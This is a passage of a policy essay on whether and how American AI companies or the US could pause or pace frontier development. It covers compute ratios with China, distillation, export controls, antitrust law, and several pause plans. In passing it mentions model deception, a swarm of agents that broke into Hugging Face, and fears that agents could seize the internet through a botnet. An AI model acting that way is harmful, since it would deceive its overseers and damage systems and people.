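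The lead between American companies is far shorter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and scored a record 174 on Epoch's index, 5 points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, Epoch had found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Five points is about four months of progress at the long-run pace, yet Anthropic held the top place alone for eight days at most. A single company that paused would therefore start with almost no public lead over its nearest American rival, even if the United States were more than six months ahead of China.

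### Nine times the compute, twice the speed

The lead in compute is much larger. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* put the United States at 77% of total capacity and China at 12%, a ratio of just over six to one. Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven to one. Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published in October by the research organisation Forethought, and argues that this advantage gives the United States room to slow down.

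Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only how it would affect American security. Laboratories might pace themselves, for example, by capping the compute they use for research while continuing to sell and use AI.

The country's ninefold advantage becomes a smaller one for each laboratory, presumably because more American companies share the total. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. It can use this to run more experiments at once and, increasingly, to employ more AI systems as researchers. But research does not speed up in proportion, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold edge gives about 1.9 times the research speed, if both sides have equally capable models. If speed grows as a power a of compute, then

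3.5ᵃ = 1.9, so a = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

Speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a laboratory needs about four times the compute to go twice as fast. By the same rule, an American company with a fifth more compute than another American company would be only about 10% faster.

A laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute can slow down a great deal before the rival gains on it. It can match the rival's speed by using the same amount of compute for research, which is at most 1/3.5, or 29%, of its own. The other 71% can go to safety, security and customers. If it uses twice as much compute for research as the rival, it moves about 1.4 times as fast and adds around five months to its lead every year. The 29% does not depend on the exponent, roughly estimated at 1.9, because equal compute gives equal speed whatever the exponent is.

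All this supports pacing, but not a full halt. A laboratory that spends nothing on research makes no progress, and its lead shrinks by a month for every month its rival works at normal speed. The chips help it only after it resumes research. If a six-month halt used up a six-month lead, a laboratory running 1.9 times as fast as its rival could rebuild that lead in just under seven months. This is somewhat reassuring if the dangerous capabilities are still years away, but much less so if they might arrive during those seven months.

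Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow the United States down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. This is plausible, but a laboratory could slow its research and still have accidents. Parrack also argues that if models on both sides were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many of them, in the economy and in the armed forces. And if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left over as China, since (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17. This assumes that the United States matches China's research compute only once. If three American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would still be 15.

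### How the compute advantage could fail

Parrack considers three ways this argument might break down: China pools its compute and the United States cannot, export controls fail while the United States is slowing down, or the United States accidentally lets China pull ahead.

Pooling matters because the 3.5-fold edge is over one Chinese laboratory, not all of China. Parrack estimates that if China put half of its compute into research, each American frontier laboratory could match that with a small fraction of its own. If so, pooling would pose little threat, but this doesn't follow from the 3.5-fold edge alone. If the Chinese laboratory in the comparison held a fifth of the country's compute, a national project with all of it would have 1.4 times as much as the American laboratory and, by the same square-root rule, would be about 1.2 times as fast. American companies could pool too, but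 they compete with each other and would need a reason, or an order, to combine.

America's compute advantage rests partly on export controls, its rules on who may buy or use advanced chips abroad. These controls have leaked badly. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data that point to $3 billion worth of chips smuggled through Malaysia alone. Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and got as much as a quarter of their computing power that way, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). A new American rule closed that route in November 2026.

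Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms under two policies. With strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, and an end to licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, the ratio in 2027 rises from 6:1 to 12:1. Losing a quarter of Chinese compute would by itself raise it only to 8:1, so much of the gain depends on the other measures. By 2030 the ratio is 17:1 if China's own chip production grows slowly and 5:1 if it grows fast. Under the second policy, President Trump takes a more transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies. The ratio then peaks at 7:1 in 2027 and falls to between 5:1 and 3:1 by 2030.

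Even at three to one, the United States could match a Chinese research effort with a third of its own compute or less. Failing export controls would narrow that margin over several years, so they would matter more for a long period of pacing than for a six-month halt. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Forecasts of the delay vary. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project expects that China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, or in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would only make that happen sooner.

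Some supporters of pacing think it needs strong controls. Rhodium Group describes their argument that AI that builds its own successors would be so powerful that the United States could slow down only if China did too. Anthropic makes a related argument in two scenarios for 2028. America keeps its lead if it tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying its models, and China catches up if it does not. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures. The compute figures make it doubtful that gentle pacing depends on slowing China, since the United States could match China's speed without doing so. They give more support to the claim that a full halt depends on it.

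DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed by six months about a single model, so a government could misjudge its lead and lose it by accident. If it believed it could safely pause for eight months but really had only two, it would find out too late. At the estimated 1.9 times its rival's speed, a laboratory three months behind could catch up in a little over three months. That assumes being ahead doesn't make the rival faster, but recursive self-improvement could speed the rival up enough to cancel the American advantage in compute. Rhodium Group treats it as an open question whether fully automated AI research would give the front-runner a decisive lead or work more gradually. If the lead does become decisive, pausing too long just before that point could mean losing it permanently.

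### What followers take from the leader

The estimate of research speed does not fit easily with the history of the lead. If American laboratories were 1.9 times as fast, they should have gained almost 11 months on China every year. Yet since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and never exceeded 14. Part of the explanation may be that the compute advantage used to be smaller, that AI has only recently become a useful researcher, or that American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Surely it is also partly that followers do not have to discover everything themselves. If copying made up the whole difference, it would account for 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, of Chinese progress. This rough estimate is probably too high, but it shows that copying could account for a large share.

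A follower can gain from the leader's progress by distilling the leader's model, which means training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. It can also steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and get the whole model at once. Or it can read published research or see which approach has worked. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that most advances by either the US or China quickly spread to the other or are stolen by it, so the quality of models depends mainly on compute.

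Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI makes this point about laboratories that are short of compute, noting that a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a technique. A published algorithm may well help both sides equally. Distillation helps followers more, because the leading company has no stronger rival's model to learn from.

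On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is a common technique and is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). Both accounts may be biased, since Washington wants to justify restrictions and Chinese companies want credit for their own work.

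Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US and supports an American pause, argues that it would also slow competitors, because they would no longer have American frontier research to imitate and would take longer to reach the same insights alone. Carl Shulman, who opposes an early American pause because it would shrink the lead, grants that this is partly true. But he expects the gap to close anyway, and thinks the rival would slow down mostly early on, when a slowdown matters less.

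### How long a six-month lead would last

This dispute matters because a lead lasts longer during a pause if the rival depends on copying the leader. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and halts for six months. If the rival keeps its full speed, the lead disappears. If half of the rival's progress came from copying and that half stops at once, the rival advances only three months, and three months of lead remain. In general, if the lead starts at L months and k is the share of the rival's progress that stops with the leader, a halt of d months leaves a lead of L − d(1 − k). The lead runs out after L/(1 − k) months, which is 12 months for a six-month lead when k is one half.

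This overstates how long the lead would last, because a rival six months behind can keep learning from everything the leader has already released until it catches up. Suppose that copying supplies half of the rival's progress when the gap is six months, and that this contribution shrinks in proportion to the gap. The lead after t months is then 12e^(−t/12) − 6, which reaches zero after about eight months. From then on, the rival moves ahead through its own research alone, at half its former speed. The table gives all three cases, in months of progress at the rival's usual speed.

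| Length of halt | Rival keeps full speed | Copying stops at once | Copying fades as the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 ahead | 4.5 ahead | 3.3 ahead |
| 6 months | Level | 3.0 ahead | 1.3 ahead |
| 9 months | 3.0 behind | 1.5 ahead | 0.3 behind |
| 12 months | 6.0 behind | Level | 1.8 behind |

In the more realistic last column, Elmore's argument makes little difference for a three-month pause but a large difference for a year-long one. For a pause of up to six months, the leader would be safer planning as if the rival kept nearly all of its speed. The remaining lead also helps determine q, the chance of still being first, in the earlier formula for total risk.

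The leader can get closer to the middle column by making its models harder to copy. It can block customers who seem to be distilling them, keep new models internal and guard the weights. Parrack regards time for this work as one of the main benefits of pacing, and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can take most of it overnight. Frontier laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state's spies without help, according to a 2024 RAND report that Parrack cites. A pause spent on security could therefore save more of the lead than it used up. If there were a one in four chance of losing a six-month lead to theft, the expected loss would be a month and a half, which is more than the month lost to a one-month halt that removed the danger. But a month is probably too short to secure a laboratory against a government, and engineers could do some of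 the work while research continued.

The restrictions of November 2026 will test how much of China's speed came from American technology. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, says Chinese companies stayed close by using smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, and that Washington and the American laboratories acted against all three that month. He expects the American lead, previously three to six months, to grow to nine. If he is right, the United States will have more time for a pause, but Elmore's argument will be weaker, because rivals that can no longer copy American models lose less when American laboratories stop making better ones.

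## Would a pause protect the companies already in front?

A company that pauses while others continue should fall behind, yet critics also accuse the leading AI companies of wanting a pause to protect their position. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without doing much else, in an essay that Felstead (2026) discusses in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Three months later Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption from antitrust (competition) law wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). Both can be right, because Anthropic was describing a company that pauses alone, while Ferguson was describing regulation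 that would also hold back new competitors.

### How a halt could help the leaders

A ban on all new training would freeze the ranking on the day it began, so the date could matter. If a ban had begun on 10 November 2026, Anthropic's lead on Epoch AI's index, which lasted at most eight days, would have lasted as long as the ban. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* argues that the order is still unsettled, with OpenAI most visible among consumers, Anthropic apparently ahead with businesses, and even Google and Microsoft "hardly inevitable winners". Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) describe the industry as highly concentrated. If they are right, a ban would have less competition to suppress. They also argue that regulation can help companies that build on the leaders' technology, so a strict rule would not necessarily favour incumbents.

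During a ban on training, the leading companies would still earn subscription revenue from their finished models. They could also spend less on research and buy chips for when training resumed. A start-up without a finished model would have nothing to sell and might go out of business before the ban ended.

Licences and audits favour large companies because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. If an approval cost $20 million (an invented figure), it would take 0.1% of a $20 billion research budget but 10% of a $200 million one. Developers of open-weight models also object because they cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, or monitor how those people use it. A licence that required either would in effect prohibit open release. Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to an article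 in Lawfare. This exemption would relieve most small developers, but a company would face the full cost just as it became able to challenge the leaders.

An agreement among the leaders could also work as a cartel. Oil producers can raise their profits by agreeing to pump less, and AI companies could agree to improve their models less while charging the same for them. Fudenberg and Koh's race model helps show when this would be profitable. In their worked example, a step forward adds 2 to a company's own profit and takes 1 from its rival's. Suppose each step also costs 1.5 in research. A company that stops alone saves 1.5 but gives up 2, so it keeps going. If both stop, each saves 1.5 and gives up a net gain of only 1, so both are better off. Two companies in this position would profit from a joint pause even if AI were perfectly safe, and an outsider could not easily tell their agreement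 from one motivated by fear of AI.

A cartel also has to include everyone who could undercut it. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that the companies could do this, because technology executives are too competitive and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join. If the others paused while Meta kept training, they would save research costs but lose customers.

### It depends on who has to stop

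Suppose a leading American company is four months ahead of a smaller American rival and eight months ahead of a Chinese one. The eight-month gap is CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the four-month gap is invented. A pause lasts 12 months, during which the companies it binds make no progress and the others continue at full speed. The table shows each rival's position relative to the leader when the pause ends.

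| Who must stop | Smaller American rival | Chinese rival | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the frontier firms | 8 months ahead | 4 months ahead | Challengers at home and abroad |
| Every American firm | 4 months behind | 4 months ahead | The leader at home, Chinese firms abroad |
| Firms in every country | 4 months behind | 8 months behind | The leader |

If only the frontier firms pause, challengers take the lead, while a worldwide pause keeps the current leader in front. An American law does both, because it binds American challengers but not foreign ones, which is why the two complaints so often come up in the same debate. Anthropic was describing a pause that leaves challengers free to continue. Ferguson's accusation makes sense only if the rules also hold challengers back, as licences might.

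The effect on the leaders also depends on how a limit is worded. A challenger can overtake them if the rule binds only named companies, but can only catch up if it binds anyone whose model reaches the leaders' present level. PauseAI's 2024 proposal takes the second approach. Under a worldwide ceiling set at the leader's present level, both rivals in the example would draw level within eight months. The leader would keep its customers and chips but lose its technical advantage. Critics who worry mainly about entrenchment should therefore prefer a ceiling to a total ban. The drawback for safety is that more developers would have models at the highest permitted level and be ready to race when the ceiling lifted.

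### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Section 1 does not apply to a company that pauses alone, because it has made no agreement. A joint pause therefore carries a legal risk that a unilateral pause does not, even though a joint pause would bind a less careful rival and a unilateral one might let that rival take the lead.

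The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each laboratory decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk. If the laboratories sign an agreement, a court might hold it illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Notification, checking and penalties for cheating make a pause work, but they are also good evidence of an agreement.

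Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An engineers' association once argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because competition on price would endanger the public. The Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

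Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, on behalf of all such subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs date most of the agreement to 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei, and trace its beginnings to the July staff letter. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

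The complaint relies on public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs may struggle to show that this agreement had any effect, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. But a few approving remarks were enough to bring a nationwide claim, and a signed agreement would be much easier to challenge in court.

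### What government permission would change

Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. The mildest way to enable them is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would make federal action less likely, but it would not bind the states or stop customers from suing, so it would not have prevented the September case. New guidelines could help more if they led courts to judge a pause under the rule of reason.

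An exemption passed by Congress would give firmer protection. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests safe harbours for safety work, or a law modelled on the existing exemption for companies that share cybersecurity information. A pause would need a broader exemption, because companies would be limiting what they make as well as sharing information.

Congress could also order developers to stop when their models reach a specified capability. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term. Under a law, unlike an exemption, the companies also could not set the terms of their own pause or drop it when it became inconvenient.

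Antitrust specialists are wary of an exemption. The most common answer from a panel of them in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that official guidance would be useful and an exemption would not. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the developers had already shown that they do not put safety first, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That is plausible for the shared testing and pooled resources discussed in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), because companies can do both without limiting output, but it doesn't help much with an agreement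 to slow down.

The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration has shown little interest in granting one and called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

### Should anyone believe the companies?

David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he would rather discipline developers through product liability, which makes them pay for the harm their products cause, than through an approval system. Other critics were harsher. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*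 (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to form a cartel.

Sacks is right that no law stops a company from slowing down, and OpenAI had already halted some of its training that summer on its own. Liability also avoids the barrier that licences create for small firms. But it works poorly for the largest dangers, since no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. It also does not address the companies' stated reason for wanting an agreement, that their rivals would keep going.

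Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time, and that Anthropic could revise the plan whenever it got in the way. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each laboratory, as supervisors do inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He argues that evaluators without that authority would either earn much less than the staff beside them, and soon apply for jobs there, or depend on the industry's money for comparable pay. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

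This is a strong objection to voluntary inspection. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents did publish damaging findings, but they had access because OpenAI granted it. The objection is weaker against Amodei's whole plan, because *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also calls on governments to require the same inspections at other frontier companies. In June, Amodei had asked for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) immediately predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Such requests had become common by the time Vice President JD Vance described AI companies as "begging the government to regulate them", as reported in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says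 JD Vance*.

Asking for rules does not prove good faith, since a company can welcome a rule that hurts its rivals more. A tax on every model would do that, whereas a limit only at the frontier would restrict the leaders first. Defenders of the companies add that leaders have the most to lose from any pause, because investors value them for growth that depends on better models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the four largest laboratories as now putting safety over growth, even at a cost. The defence is convincing for a pause that lets challengers catch up, but much less so for one that stops everyone. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

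The two companies' plans to go public gave some indication of how much growth they would give up. In early September, before the essay, Reuters' *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026) reported that Anthropic would start marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest. Randall's *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026) reported that, after the essay, Altman called an OpenAI listing "ill-advised", while Anthropic continued to seek a $2 trillion valuation. Barmann's *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (2026) says OpenAI will probably not list until 2027.

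Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, less than ten weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, and sold about 956 million of them for roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Karpf had written in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI's delay in listing looks more like restraint, but OpenAI may have had financial reasons too. Nervous markets had by then left Anthropic as the only technology company still planning an autumn listing, according to *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*. Anthropic now has public shareholders who bought in expecting growth, which will make it harder for the company to pause alone. But as a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter, it has some legal room to put safety before their returns.

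### The same suspicion between countries

Chinese commentators make Ferguson's accusation at the national level. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes several who think Amodei and the American officials who rejected a moratorium both want to keep the United States ahead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, expects no company to slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, sees the warnings about runaway AI as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming lead.

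Amodei gave them some grounds for this. He promised to preserve the American lead, and he asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. China could reasonably wonder whether the slowdown is meant for everyone. But Qi's experts count both Amodei's support for a slowdown and the officials' opposition to it as evidence of the same motive, so it is hard to see what an American could say to change their minds.

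The suspicion fits a worldwide ban on training, which would keep Chinese developers eight months behind for as long as it lasted, but not an American pause that China stays out of. Many supporters of a pause want something close to a worldwide ban, so they have to explain why a country in second place should agree to stay there. A worldwide ceiling would be easier to defend in Beijing because Chinese developers could catch up before they had to stop, but the United States would lose the lead that Amodei promised to protect.

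## Can one side stop first and still protect itself?

In June 2026 Anthropic warned against one company pausing alone, but it also called for a way to slow or pause AI development in case systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported. By the end of November Anthropic had slowed some of its own work without waiting for a rival to match it. Others want a developer to stop outright before its rivals do. Most of their plans include an exit rule, a condition for starting again, which limits what the developer loses if nobody follows.

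### Amodei's three steps and the speed limit

Amodei's plan of September 2026 first gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. They check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not insist on this order. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators immediately, and they have since begun work there. The White House has advocated similar steps for the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence.

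A company that lets evaluators in keeps almost all of its lead, because its research continues while they work. For the same reason, letting them in doesn't slow the research by itself. It becomes useful once the company has promised to slow down and needs someone credible to confirm that it did.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the danger. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could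 take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that had built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.)

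The AI Futures Project estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The delay to automating AI research is roughly as long as the wait, presumably because the models helping with research are always that much older than they could be. The delay to automating white-collar work is longer because the lost help adds up. These figures are medians with wide ranges, and the longer wait would have to apply to every small improvement in a model.

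The six-week delay in pretraining is longer than the 14-day wait, but Lifland's model estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Measures this small hardly need an exit rule, because each wait ends on a set date whatever rivals do, and Anthropic would lose a few weeks of its lead at most.

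Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason, like Bessent's objection, does not apply to a pause that those states join. Amodei's argument depends more on the belief that AI can be made safe in time, which Lifland disputes. Lifland does not think anyone is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

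Even the extra year or two Amodei wants is longer than most estimates of that lead, so a full halt could not safely provide it. Pacing might provide some of it. Parrack estimated that a leading American laboratory could do research at 1.9 times the speed of a Chinese one. If a dangerous capability were a year away at full speed, it would be about 1.9 years away at China's speed, so slowing to that speed would gain nearly 11 months without shrinking the lead. That is close to the lower end of what Amodei wants but well short of what Lifland thinks necessary. The gain would be smaller if AI research sped up in China too.

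Amodei also expects rivals to copy good practices without any agreement, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals also copy the leader's speed, and that by Amodei's own account a company can still set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could slow down considerably more and keep much of the influence it values.

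### Stopping on a company's own terms

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, wants a frontier company to go further than Amodei. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) imagines that OpenAI or Anthropic announces a halt to capability research, including all frontier training runs and perhaps smaller capability experiments. The company defines the pause itself in terms of its existing teams and projects, and offers to revise the definition with other companies and governments so that they can join. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training.

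A company that defines its own pause can start much more easily, because it doesn't have to agree on terms with anyone first. It can also choose a pause that sacrifices little, as the pretraining delay at Anthropic shows. Moving staff to products keeps money coming in and keeps teams together for a restart. But some product work also makes models more capable, so someone would have to check what the reassigned staff were doing.

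The earlier formula for total risk shows why the exit rule is valuable. With the same invented numbers and the more dangerous rival, the risk was 0.220 without a pause, 0.204 after six months of stopping alone and 0.280 after twelve. Suppose the rival stopped too, for the whole twelve months. The leader would keep its 0.9 chance of being first, and the total risk would be

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.130

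If p is the chance that the rival joins at the start, a company that committed itself to a twelve-month pause whatever happened would face a risk of 0.130p + 0.280(1 − p). That is lower than the 0.220 risk of never pausing only if p is above 0.4. A company that resumed after six months if the rival had not joined would face a risk of at most 0.204, so it would be better off than if it never paused, even if p were zero. With a shorter lead, the company would have to resume sooner to get the same protection.

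### Pausing to start a negotiation

The AI Futures Project proposes a similar sequence for a country. Lifland writes that the United States would do best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

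An action shows seriousness only if someone who wasn't serious would be unlikely to take it. Anthropic's six-week delay would not persuade the Chinese commentators who already doubt American motives, because a company with no intention of slowing down could accept so short a delay. A halt to all research is far more convincing because it shrinks the American lead by up to a month for every month it lasts. But long talks during the halt could use up the lead the United States wants as a fallback.

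Irving's company resumes training if nobody joins it, whereas Lifland's country returns only to the slowest speed that keeps it ahead. The slower restart is safer if the talks fail, because it preserves some of the extra time. But it also gives China less reason to make a deal, because China has less to fear from a breakdown if it expects the United States to restart slowly rather than at full speed.

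### Saving the lead for the end

Scott Alexander also prefers a global pause, ideally one that lasts for decades. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls his fallback Plan C. The companies that take alignment seriously stay as far ahead as they can until their models are on the brink of superintelligence. They then agree to pause among themselves for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless competitor lasts, and "burn the lead" on alignment research. Just before that competitor would overtake them, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

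The advantage of waiting is that researchers can study, and get help from, the most advanced models. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle points right. They would have to agree to pause just when each was closest to winning, and antitrust law could treat their agreement as a cartel. Their joint lead might also be short. Anthropic and OpenAI have been almost level, so neither has much of a lead unless both take part, and a third American company that stayed out could be much closer behind them than any Chinese company.

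The plans differ most in how much of the lead a developer gives up if no rival follows.

| Whose plan | First move | What ends the restraint | Lead given up if no rival follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Evaluators, then a 14-day wait before new models can help with research | A fixed date for each model | About two to four weeks |
| Irving | One company stops capability work | Others do not pause | As long as the company waits for them |
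| Lifland | A halt to AI research and development | Talks fail and China seems set on racing | As long as the talks last |
| Alexander | None until superintelligence is close | A careless rival is about to catch up | Nearly all of it, at the end |

### The argument over "Against SURA"

Alexander's essay of 31 October 2026 opposes "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that Decker also opposed. As Alexander defines it, SURA holds that careful countries, as well as companies, have a duty to act alone. It also holds that employees who worry about alignment should resign, including those who do alignment research, even if their company is morally better than its competitors. He says SURA's supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

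Alexander's main complaint is that they would give up the fallback for a tiny improvement in the chance of a global pause, or for none. If every careful company stopped, the companies leading near the end would be the ones least likely to pause. If every alignment researcher resigned, a company that did pause would have few people left to use the time. He writes that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for the fallback. The public reaction to ChatGPT made a pause look more achievable, and he thinks the movement has since overcorrected.

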